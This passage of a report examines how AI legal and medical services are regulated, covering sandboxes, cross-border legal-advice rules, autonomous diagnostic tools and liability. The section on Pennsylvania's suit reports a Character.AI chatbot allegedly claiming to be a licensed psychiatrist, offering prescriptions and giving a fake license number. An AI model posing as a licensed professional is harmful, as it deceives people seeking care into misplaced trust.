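Neither the ruling, as Miller and Nelson quote it, nor the examples in the guidance set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. Even if a random sample of 60 of Garfield's first 600 claims contained no errors, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 5%. A solicitor might reasonably call that adequate supervision of a £7.50 letter, but it would be much harder to defend in a case that is a tenant's only chance to keep her home. Housing is relevant because Young has named small disrepair claims as a possible next area for Garfield.

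The British government has begun helping companies work out such questions. Its *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) lets them test products with advice from regulators. *AI Growth Lab case studies* describes an illustrative project in which a firm with a tool for property lawyers wants to explain why the tool flagged an issue, and to find out whether it can assure users that the tool hasn't missed other common ones. Such an assurance would address omissions directly, if it is possible to give one. Taking part in the lab doesn't count as authorization, and all existing rules still apply.

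### Utah and Arizona

Two American states have gone further by relaxing the rules. Utah's Supreme Court opened a *regulatory sandbox* in August 2020, which let companies offer legal services that the normal rules forbid, with a regulator monitoring them. The court could allow nonlawyers to own legal businesses, and allow nonlawyers or software to give legal advice. In principle, the sandbox is the closest American equivalent to a license for an AI lawyer.

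Arizona's change is narrower but applies to more firms. Since January 2021, the state has licensed *alternative business structures*, which are law firms that nonlawyers may partly or wholly own. Each must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and licensed professionals must still provide the legal services. A software company can own an Arizona law firm, but that doesn't license its chatbot to practice law. Arizona's program is closer to Garfield's arrangement, in which the regulator authorizes the firm and people are responsible for the software.

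Utah's regulator looked for three kinds of harm to clients: getting a bad legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. The second kind includes the defense our tenant missed. Companies had to report data regularly, and the regulator's published reports have shown roughly one harm-related complaint for every few thousand services. Arizona handles complaints mainly through its disciplinary system and has no comparable count of harm per service.

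Utah's complaint rate suggests that obvious failures are rare, such as a company taking a client's money and doing nothing. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of advice, because clients rarely notice a missed defense. Suppose that 10,000 people use a service, that it misses a good defense for 500 of them, and that one in 100 of those 500 finds out and complains. The regulator receives five complaints, or one for every 2,000 people, although the rate of serious error is one in 20. Most services in the sandbox also involved lawyers or other people, so the complaint rate is weak evidence about AI working alone.

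Utah required some of its riskier participants to have lawyers examine a sample of their work. This avoids the problem but costs more than counting complaints.

Utah has since tightened its entry requirements to favor services that reach people who would otherwise go without help. According to Stanford's Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, the number of authorized companies in Utah fell from a peak of 39 to 11 by April 2025, while the number in Arizona rose from 19 in 2022 to 136. Utah's court has approved the sandbox only until August 2027, so companies that rely on it can't be sure their services will remain legal after that.

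## Whose rules apply when AI legal advice crosses a border?

Garfield's license covers England and Wales, and Utah's sandbox covers only that state. A general chatbot answers questions almost everywhere, so a user in one country can easily get an answer from a provider in another about the law of a third.

Suppose a woman in Munich rents a flat in Kraków under a lease governed by Polish law. Her landlord writes that she must leave within a month. She asks an American company's chatbot, in German, whether he can do that. The chatbot may assume from her language that the flat is in Germany and reply that landlords must normally give about three months' notice. That is roughly right for Munich but doesn't answer her question about Kraków. Even if the chatbot applies Polish law, it may make more errors than it would with German law.

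### How lawyers cross borders

American states have long had to deal with lawyers who advise clients in other states. In the early 1990s, lawyers from the New York firm Birbrower traveled to California to help a company with a software dispute. None of them had a California license. In 1998, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Birbrower v. Superior Court* that the firm could not collect its fee for its work in the state.

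The court added that a lawyer can practice law in California without going there, for example by advising a California client on California law by phone or computer. But sending an email into the state doesn't automatically count as practicing law there. The test is whether the lawyer did enough in California, or had a continuing relationship with a client there that created legal duties.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.5, which most states have adopted in some form, lets lawyers from one state work temporarily in another if, for example, a local lawyer takes an active part in the case or the work grows out of their practice at home. Without a local license, they may not open an office or keep up any other "systematic and continuous presence," which need not be physical, according to the official comment.

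The EU gives lawyers from its member states more freedom to practise across borders. Under a 1977 directive, they can serve clients in another member state temporarily, using their home title. The host country may require them to work with a local lawyer in court, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that it can't impose this on every visiting lawyer regardless of experience. A 1998 directive lets them practise permanently in another member state after registering with the local authority, and they may then advise on the host country's law as well as their own. After three years of regular practice in that law, they can usually join the local profession without an exam.

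A Polish lawyer could therefore open an office in Munich and answer the woman's question there. A New York lawyer could register in Munich too, but only to advise on American and international law.

These rules all attach duties to a licensed person in a particular place, someone who has passed an exam and whom a bar can identify and discipline. A chatbot has no home license for another country to recognize, and "temporary" practice means little for a service that is available everywhere all the time.

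### Who may answer her question?

Germany's Legal Services Act, the RDG, allows only legally authorized people to provide out-of-court legal services. *Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz und Legal Tech* (2019), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the RDG also covers services from abroad if they concern German law. The woman's question concerns Polish law, so the RDG probably doesn't apply if the company answers it entirely from the United States.

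*The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* (Meyer and Luz Barreiros, 2025) interprets the Act more broadly, as covering any legal service for a client in Germany. But the Act covers services provided entirely from abroad only when they concern German law, which favors the narrower reading.

Someone in Munich who is an expert in Polish law but not a lawyer would have to register before answering her. According to Bremen's public service portal, registering to advise on foreign law requires, among other things, proof of theoretical and practical expertise and insurance of at least €250,000 per claim. A company that registers has to name at least one responsible person. The American company needs none of this to answer the same question from abroad, unless its staff in Germany help provide the service. Poland's rules mainly protect professional titles and representation in court,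 so they probably wouldn't stop the company either.

If she asked about a flat in Munich instead, the RDG could apply to the American company. But large American AI companies often contract with European users through an Irish subsidiary, and it is disputed whether the RDG covers online providers in other EU member states. According to the parliamentary research service, the prevailing view in 2019 was that EU e-commerce rules exempt them. The exemption covers only services provided wholly online, so a single phone call could end it. The research service also doubted that a company could escape the RDG by moving its headquarters within the EU, because the Act protects consumers.

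### Smartlaw and the individual case

Where the RDG applies, a court must still decide whether the software provides a legal service. The Act defines this as any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. The leading decision concerns Smartlaw, a contract generator sold by the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Users answered questions, and the program assembled a contract from prepared blocks of text. The publisher promised documents "in lawyer quality" in its advertising, and a bar association sued.

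Meyer and Luz Barreiros trace the case through three courts. In 2019, the Regional Court of Cologne held that the generator was a legal service because its users got a document ready to sign and its programmers had done the same legal analysis as a lawyer, only earlier. An appeal court disagreed in 2020, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice also disagreed in September 2021. The federal court reasoned that Wolters Kluwer had written the text for typical cases before any customer arrived, that the generator couldn't ask about or account for unusual features of a case, and that its users knew they were filling in a fixed scheme. The company still had to drop some of its advertising claims.

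Most of these reasons count against a chatbot. The woman in Munich can describe anything unusual about her lease, and the chatbot can ask follow-up questions and change its answer. She also expects it to apply the law to her situation. A provider could argue that only a human can perform a legal service, but the appeal court in *Smartlaw* attributed the program's work to the company that built and offered it. Meyer and Luz Barreiros leave open how courts would treat systems like ChatGPT.

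They also point out that a ruling against Smartlaw would have limited who could sell the generator but would not have improved its contracts. They suggest that the law could instead set requirements for how such software is built. That would do more for a user without a lawyer than a rule about who may profit from the product.

In Germany, legal software companies can already become licensed by registering as debt collectors, which requires proof of expertise. In 2018, two chambers of the same Berlin court disagreed about whether this registration covered an online service that calculated whether tenants were paying too much rent and then pursued their landlords. The Federal Court of Justice allowed the service in 2019. Our tenant could use such a service only to claim money, so it couldn't help with her notice to leave.

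### Japan's test asks whether there is a dispute

Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act bans people who aren't lawyers from handling legal cases as a business for pay. The law firm Paul Hastings recounts that Japan's justice ministry once told an anonymous inquirer that paid AI contract review might break this rule. After a debate about the warning's chilling effect, the ministry published a guideline on AI contract services, *ＡＩ等を用いた契約書等関連業務支援サービスの提供と弁護士法第72条との関係について* (2023). Under it, a service can violate Article 72 only if it meets all three of these conditions:

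- **Payment.** A free service normally falls outside the ban, but not if it steers users toward a paid one.
- **A legal case.** There must be a dispute or doubt about legal rights comparable to a lawsuit. Ordinary contract negotiations usually don't qualify.
- **Legal work.** Filling in a template from fixed choices normally doesn't count. Drafting a contract from a free description of the situation, or pointing out legal risks specific to it, may count.

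Japan normally allows even a service that meets all three if a lawyer examines each result and corrects it where necessary. The lawyer may work at a law firm or for the company whose contract it is.

On August 21, 2026, the ministry added a second guideline, *ビジネス分野におけるＡＩ等法務業務支援サービス提供と弁護士法第７２条の関係について*. It covers general-purpose AI as well as specialized legal products, but only for business users. The ministry warns that consumer services may need separate consideration.

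The new guideline addresses an argument that American providers also make, that the user, not the company, does the legal work. The ministry concludes that a user's prompt may merely trigger what the provider designed the service to do, in which case the whole process can count as the provider's act. It relies on a 2014 Supreme Court decision, which held that a website's operators had distributed obscene videos when the site automatically sent them to customers who clicked to download them.

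However, the ministry generally doesn't hold a provider responsible for the use of its service in disputes if the provider did not design the service for them, gave it no special features for them, and takes steps against misuse. A provider risks being held responsible if it knows that more than an exceptional few users rely on the service in disputes and does nothing. The ministry does not require providers to monitor users, which gives providers a reason to avoid learning how their services are used.

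Several of its recommendations are meant to ensure that a responsible person can be reached. A provider should have a contact point in Japan for complaints and incidents. If the service goes beyond searching and summarizing, a lawyer qualified in Japan should take a real part in designing it, for example by reviewing specifications and changes, rather than being involved in name only. The ministry also reminds foreign companies doing continuing business in Japan that company law requires them to register and appoint representatives, at least one of whom must live there.

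If the woman had received a notice to leave her flat in Osaka, the Japanese test would point toward a violation by any paid chatbot that assessed it, because her landlord wants her out and a dispute is close to unavoidable. The German test would probably lead to the same result for a flat in Munich, but because the chatbot assesses her individual case. The two tests differ for a tenant who wants a chatbot to draft a new lease with a friendly landlord. That can still be an individual legal assessment in Germany, but in Japan it normally isn't a legal case.

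Japan's rules may change again. Jiji Press' *Japan Compiles New Guidelines on AI Use in Legal Biz* reports that the ministry plans to set up an expert panel by March 2027 and that new rules could take effect as early as fiscal 2028.

### Which regulator can act?

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output. The American company therefore can't avoid the Act by keeping its staff and servers at home. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers that breach their duties for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,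 whichever is higher.

But the Act doesn't say who may give legal advice, and it doesn't require an answer about Polish notice periods to be right.

Professional regulators care more about the quality of advice but have less reach. When the RDG applies, German authorities can fine a provider or order it to stop. The Federal Office of Justice took over this role from the federal states' justice authorities in 2025. Competitors can also seek an injunction. IPRspr, a collection of German decisions on cross-border private law, records a suit that a Cologne lawyer brought under an older law against a debt adviser who worked only from the Netherlands. None of this helps much if the question is about Polish law and the RDG doesn't apply. A regulator in the company's home state has power over the company but little reason to protect a tenant in Munich.

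Whether a company obeys an order also depends on what it has to lose. A large provider with an Irish subsidiary and millions of paying European customers will probably comply. A small company with no assets in Europe may ignore a German fine, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. And if the woman runs a downloaded model on her own computer, there is no online service for a regulator to shut down.

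### Which court would hear her case?

Her dispute with the landlord belongs in the Polish courts, because EU law gives courts in the country where a property is located exclusive jurisdiction over most lease disputes. She can't move it to Munich by agreement or because she lives there.

She could, however, sue the AI company in Munich. EU law lets consumers sue a company in their own country's courts when it directs its business there, even if the company is American. The company's terms also couldn't take away her mandatory protections under German consumer law. If she rented the flat for her business and used the chatbot for that purpose, she would lose this advantage.

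The Munich judge would then have to determine, probably with an expert's help, whether the chatbot had misstated Polish law. That expert might be the first qualified person to read the answer, long after the claimant had moved out. If she won, she could enforce the judgment fairly easily against a subsidiary in Ireland. She would first have to ask an American court to recognize the judgment if the company had assets only in the United States. Which claims she could bring, including under the EU's new product liability rules, is a separate question.

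### Who is competent to check the answer?

Any German lawyer may advise her on foreign law, but most know little about Polish leases. A Polish housing lawyer would know the answer but might not read the chatbot's German. The best reviewer is a Polish lawyer who reads German, and that person may well have an office in Munich under the 1998 directive.

So the power to stop the service, the jurisdiction over the landlord and the knowledge to judge the answer can all be in different places. Law firms that serve clients in several countries solve this by asking a colleague in the right office. Some new firms are trying to do the same with AI.

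*AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion* (Rose, 2026) describes Manifest, which handles business immigration through a law firm licensed in Arizona. Manifest aims to reach more than 100 jurisdictions and open 40 offices within a year. All the offices would use the same software, with a central team and experienced local counsel. The British office will probably answer to the Immigration Advice Authority, a specialized regulator, instead of holding a law firm license. Sophy King, who heads the international business, is not a lawyer but plans to employ lawyers and other immigration professionals.

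*European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) describes Lina, which works as a franchise. A British technology company owns the brand and the software, whose AI agents do most of the preparation for legal work. Separate law firms, led by local lawyers, advise the clients. The first has just opened in Brussels, and a French one is due by the end of 2026. Lina also plans to apply for a license as an alternative business structure in England. Its founder says it is much easier to turn a technology company into a law firm there than in Belgium.

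Both companies centralize the software but keep locally qualified people for the advice. This is good evidence that they see local knowledge and licenses as hard to replace, but it doesn't show how much of the software's output their lawyers read. King says that with AI, "you keep your team small on purpose," and a small team in each country may have little time for case-by-case review. Because the offices share software, an update that makes it worse at spotting exceptions could also give them all flawed drafts on the same day, although lawyers in one office could warn the others.

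Neither company would currently help the woman in Munich. Manifest handles only business immigration, and Poland isn't among the four countries Lina wants to enter next.

### Blocking by location

For legal services provided from abroad, whether the RDG applies depends on which country's law the question concerns, not on where the user is. A provider worried about German law could easily refuse legal questions from users in Germany, but it would be filtering by the wrong criterion. The table assumes that the company works entirely from the United States and that a chatbot's answer counts as a legal service.

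| Where the user is | Which flat she asks about | Does the RDG apply? | Does the block stop the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Kraków | Probably not | Yes |
| Munich | Munich | Yes | Yes |
| Vienna, on holiday | Munich | Yes | No |

A user can also bypass the block with software that hides her location. Blocking by subject would fit the law better, but the system would have to recognize which law governs each question.

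Japan's justice ministry considered a related measure that would have stopped AI services from producing court papers and settlement agreements. Providers objected that users could easily get around the filter and that it would block legitimate work. Some legal practitioners replied that providers could at least block requests for documents with titles like "complaint," which have hardly any use outside court. The ministry decided not to recommend output blocking for now and left the choice to providers.

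A simpler measure would help the woman more. Before answering, the chatbot could ask where the flat is and which law the lease names. It could then state which country's law it is applying, which she can check herself.

### A responsible lawyer in each country

Regulators could instead require a provider to have a responsible lawyer for each market. Responsibility for an answer should depend on the law it concerns, not on where the user lives. Otherwise a German lawyer would be responsible when a user in Germany asks about a Polish lease. The lawyers would have to test the system and review a sample of its answers.

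By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% takes 300 error-free answers per legal system, or 30,000 for 100 systems. If each answer takes an hour to check, the work would occupy about 18 lawyers for a year. A large AI company could afford this, but a small one probably couldn't. The company would also learn which countries' law its AI handles badly.

Germany's current rules get in the way of this remedy. The parliamentary research service explains that a company without permission to provide legal services can't get around the restriction by employing a lawyer, because the lawyer may do only what the company may do. A law firm, however, may use the same software freely. A provider would therefore need to work through an independent firm, as Lina does, or get its own registration.

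### Recognizing another country's approval

Under mutual recognition, one country's approval of an AI service would be valid in others, much as a Polish lawyer's license lets her work in Germany. This would spare providers dozens of applications. But the EU can trust a lawyer's home license partly because she is answerable to regulators in both countries and has a professional duty not to take on work she isn't competent to do. An AI system will usually answer even questions it isn't competent to handle. If England's regulator approved a chatbot after testing it on English debt claims, a German regulator would learn almost nothing from the approval about the chatbot's answers on Polish leases.

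Countries would do better to recognize each other's test results than each other's general licenses. A Polish authority could test a named version of a system on Polish housing law, in Polish and German, and publish the results. German regulators could then accept them for users in Munich without finding their own experts in Polish housing law. The woman would benefit even if no regulator could stop the service, because she could see how often it gets questions like hers wrong. Each country would have to test only its own law, though small countries might struggle to pay for it. If more than one authority could certify systems on the same law, companies would look for the most lenient one.

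## What has medicine required of AI that works without a clinician?

A published test of one AI system on one narrow question, like the Polish housing test, would be new in law but not in medicine. Regulators have approved software that reads medical images and gives results that people act on without a specialist checking them. They could do this because medicine often has a *reference standard*, an agreed way to find the right answer, which lets researchers count how often the software is wrong. Other medical AI has reached patients with much weaker evidence.

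### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening and early treatment can reduce the risk of blindness from it by about 56%, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, but many patients never see an eye specialist. IDx-DR moves the screening to the family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both retinas, and within seconds the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the photographs aren't good enough.

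*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 test of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American primary care practices. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialized center in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

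In all, 819 people had both a full grading and a usable result from the software:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The trial's official figures are 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. The official specificity is higher because it corrects for the extra high-risk patients the researchers enrolled to get enough cases.

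The researchers had set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance, after discussing them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To pass the statistical test, the results only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, which they did comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could still be slightly under the 85% goal.

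The software missed one case in eight, but it caught 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining eyes in the usual way detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Guidelines also call for yearly checks of people with no or mild disease, so a patient the software misses should be checked again a year later.

A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, who decides on treatment. A false alarm leads to an unneeded appointment, but not directly to unnecessary treatment. The software couldn't grade the photographs of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease, so a clinic should also refer patients whose photographs can't be graded.

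In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The authorization covers only diabetic retinopathy, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Eleven people in the trial had a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a result of no retinopathy detected, which did not refer them to a specialist. This is an error of omission, like the tenant's missing defense, but the doctor can know beforehand exactly what the test leaves out.

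The system performed worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, where an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and a stricter reference standard. Measured error rates depend partly on the standard experts agree to use. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a later Dutch study in which sensitivity was between 79% and 91% and specificity between 85% and 94%, depending on how the researchers graded the disease.

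Other companies have since run similar trials. The FDA has also approved EyeArt, whose maker reports 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients, again using a reading center's experts as the standard.

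### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Tuberculosis (TB) often shows up on a chest X-ray, but many of the places with the most TB have few people who can read one. Morton reports in *WHO recommends CAD with chest x-rays to fight tuberculosis* that health services diagnosed and treated 7.1 million of the estimated 10 million people with the disease in 2019.

In March 2021, WHO conditionally recommended that tuberculosis screening programs may use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. It rated the evidence as low certainty. Whether software or a person reads the X-ray, people with a suspicious image then have a laboratory test for the bacteria, typically on a sputum sample, because an X-ray can't confirm the diagnosis.

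The software typically gives each X-ray a score, and the program chooses the threshold above which it sends people for the laboratory test. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, and can afford 1,100 laboratory tests. These numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | TB cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 3,065 | 95 |
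| High | 85% | 90% | 1,075 | 85 |

The low threshold flags more of the sick people, but the program could test only about a third of the people it flags. If the program chose whom to test at random, it would find about 34 cases. With the high threshold, it could test everyone flagged and find 85. The better threshold therefore depends on how many tests the program can run.

The right threshold also depends on the local population. Scars from an earlier case of TB can look like active disease, for example, so a threshold that works in one district may flag far too many people in another. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) concludes that the software's value depends on threshold calibration, clinical workflow and capacity for confirmatory testing, as well as on accuracy. To calibrate the software, a screening program can give the laboratory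 test to a sample of people at every score, including low ones, and see which scores the real cases received. This requires a laboratory but no radiologist, so a place without radiologists can still check the AI.

WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three products. Their makers have since released new versions, and many competitors have appeared. In June 2025, WHO approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2025) kept the same conditional recommendation in a newer guideline.

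### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing AI on a decision that is harder to check, which is whether to renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system. By its count, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

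The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for an AI that renews prescriptions. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The original list of drugs the AI may renew has 192 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

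A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system compares the label with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or something suggests a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

Physicians check less as the program grows:

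| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't specify how high that rate must be to move on. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to the state's medical board, says that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", again without a number. IDx-DR could have failed its trial, but it is hard to say what result would count as a failure in Utah. The state can still cancel the program at any time. The first phase is also so short that even if 250 patients had no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

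Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

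The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Even at 97%, neither physician would approve 30 of every 1,000 renewals that the AI recommended. In the third phase, reviewers who sampled 10% would see about three of those 30. Some of the 30 might be harmless, since the physicians' usual objection was missing information.

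The agreement rate also can't reveal errors caused by information the AI failed to gather, because the physicians judged each renewal on the same information the AI had. For example, a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail might feel well, answer every question honestly, and have normal pharmacy records. The AI and the physician could then both renew a drug that she should no longer take at that dose, even though a blood test in her medical record would have shown the problem.

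The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to such records. It recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share them or take a free video appointment, because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement could exclude many of them. The memo also argues that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than people assume, because busy clinics approve many with little review and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills based on their own records. The comparison is fair, but the memo concedes that it is incomplete, since a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions.

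The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs, including blood thinners. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the office reports that one drug has come off the list and that an outside evaluation has begun. It also reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. About three months into the program, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reports shows little about how safe the AI would be on its own. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

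Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says that the program carries malpractice insurance. The agreement doesn't require any, and the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice until at least May 2026, when the memo proposed deleting that clause.

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the program. They objected that the board had heard about it only after it began and that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing each renewal. Physicians were still doing so in July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

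The list of drugs may also grow. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello warns about this kind of "scope creep," in which a system changes after approval without the same scrutiny. Physician agreement with the AI on blood pressure pills would be weak evidence of how well it handles injections.

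### Chatbots that claimed to be psychiatrists

Unlike Doctronic, which asked regulators first, a chatbot on Character.AI allegedly offered medical care without permission. Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. Pennsylvania sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, on May 1, 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks the court to "restrain the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery" under the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act.

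A state investigator opened a Character.AI account and found a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that he told it he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. According to the suit, the chatbot offered to schedule an assessment and said it could prescribe medication. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that the chatbot falsely claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake license number.

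The company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that prominent disclaimers describe its characters as fictional and meant for entertainment. No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* analyzed the case.

Pennsylvania's case looks easier than Nippon Life's against OpenAI. The state itself enforces the licensing law, and a chatbot's claim to hold a license is false no matter how good its advice is. But the Act, like the Illinois law, applies to a "person," so Character Technologies could argue that a chatbot isn't one. It could also point out that a user created Emilie.

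The state wants the court to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and from giving medical advice. An order that banned only the posing would remove one reason for users to trust a chatbot too much, but it wouldn't affect a chatbot that says it is an AI and then recommends the wrong drug.

### What law can borrow

The closest legal equivalent to IDx-DR would decide only whether a lawyer should look at a case. Suppose 1,000 tenants facing eviction answer a fixed set of questions, and 200 of them have a good defense. Software as accurate as IDx-DR would refer about 174 of those 200 and 74 tenants who have no good defense. Lawyers would read about 248 cases instead of 1,000, but about 26 tenants with a good defense would never reach a lawyer.

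A charity could test this software much as Abràmoff and colleagues tested theirs. Three housing lawyers who had not seen the software's answer would interview each tenant and vote on whether she has a defense worth reviewing. The charity would set the required sensitivity before the test and leave the software unchanged during it. Tenants would enter their own facts, as ordinary staff took the photographs in the eye trial.

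It is harder to find the right answer in law, though this varies by question:

| Question | Where the right answer comes from | Would a second source agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this patient have TB? | A laboratory test | Nearly always |
| Does she have more than mild retinopathy? | Three trained readers | Usually |
| Should her prescription continue? | A physician's judgment | Often |
| When must the tenant file her answer? | The rule and the court calendar | Nearly always |
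| Did the landlord take too long to fix the heating? | A judge's decision | Not necessarily |

Filing deadlines are as easy to check as TB and easier to check than prescriptions. On the heating question, a panel of three lawyers could split two to one, and the judge could agree with the dissenter. Even the judge's decision is a weak standard, because another judge might have ruled the other way on the same facts. If the charity left out every case on which its lawyers disagree, the error rate would apply only to easy cases, and the software would also need to identify the hard ones and refer them.

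Medical screening can also tolerate more errors than an eviction case because it is repeated. If IDx-DR misses 12.8% of cases at each annual screening and the misses are independent, only 1.6% of patients with the disease will be missed twice in a row. The real figure is probably higher, since the software may be more likely to miss an eye it has missed before. The tenant has 10 court days and usually one chance, so a sensitivity of 87% may be too low for her even if it is good enough for an eye test.

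Referral works only if someone can take the referred cases. A charity with lawyers for only 100 of the 248 referred tenants would need to decide which to help first.

Finally, evidence about a medical tool applies more readily to new places than evidence about a legal tool. Retinas look much the same in Kraków and California, and a TB program can adjust its threshold for a new district, but a legal tool needs a new test for each country's law.

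## Who is liable when an unreviewed answer causes harm?

Suppose the California tenant's chatbot gets her deadline wrong. She was handed the eviction papers, so she has 10 court days to file an answer. She tells the chatbot how she got the papers, but it treats them as mailed and adds 10 calendar days. She files on the 14th court day. By then the landlord has a default judgment, and she has to move, which costs her $12,000 in movers, motel bills and a year of higher rent. She may have claims against several parties. Showing that the date was wrong would be easy, but she would also have to prove different things against each of them.

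### The tenant pays first

The tenant bears the loss unless she can pass it on to someone else. She can first ask the court to cancel the default judgment. A California judge may do this within six months if the default resulted from an excusable mistake, but might decide that trusting a chatbot was not excusable. If a lawyer had missed the deadline for her and admitted it under oath, the judge would normally have to cancel the judgment, and the lawyer would have to pay the landlord's resulting legal costs.

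A late filing isn't misconduct, so the court probably wouldn't fine her. Her risk would be higher if the draft also cited invented cases. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) found that since mid-2023, American courts had ordered at least 24 self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database to pay money for how they used AI in litigation. More than half of those penalties had come since December 2025.

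That is a small number for a database that held more than 1,000 American cases by June. Charlotin told Strom that the invented material was often just one of many factors, and that many of these people were "also vexatious litigants." The largest award, more than $66,000 in legal fees, was against a man who claimed the rights to web addresses such as a.com. He kept citing fake cases after apologizing for earlier ones, which puts him in a very different position from a tenant who makes one honest mistake.

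The opposing party can also lose money. An employment lawyer told Strom that defending a case against a self-represented plaintiff who uses AI can cost 10% to 15% more than usual. The defendant bears that extra cost unless a court orders the plaintiff to pay it.

### What disclaimers can do

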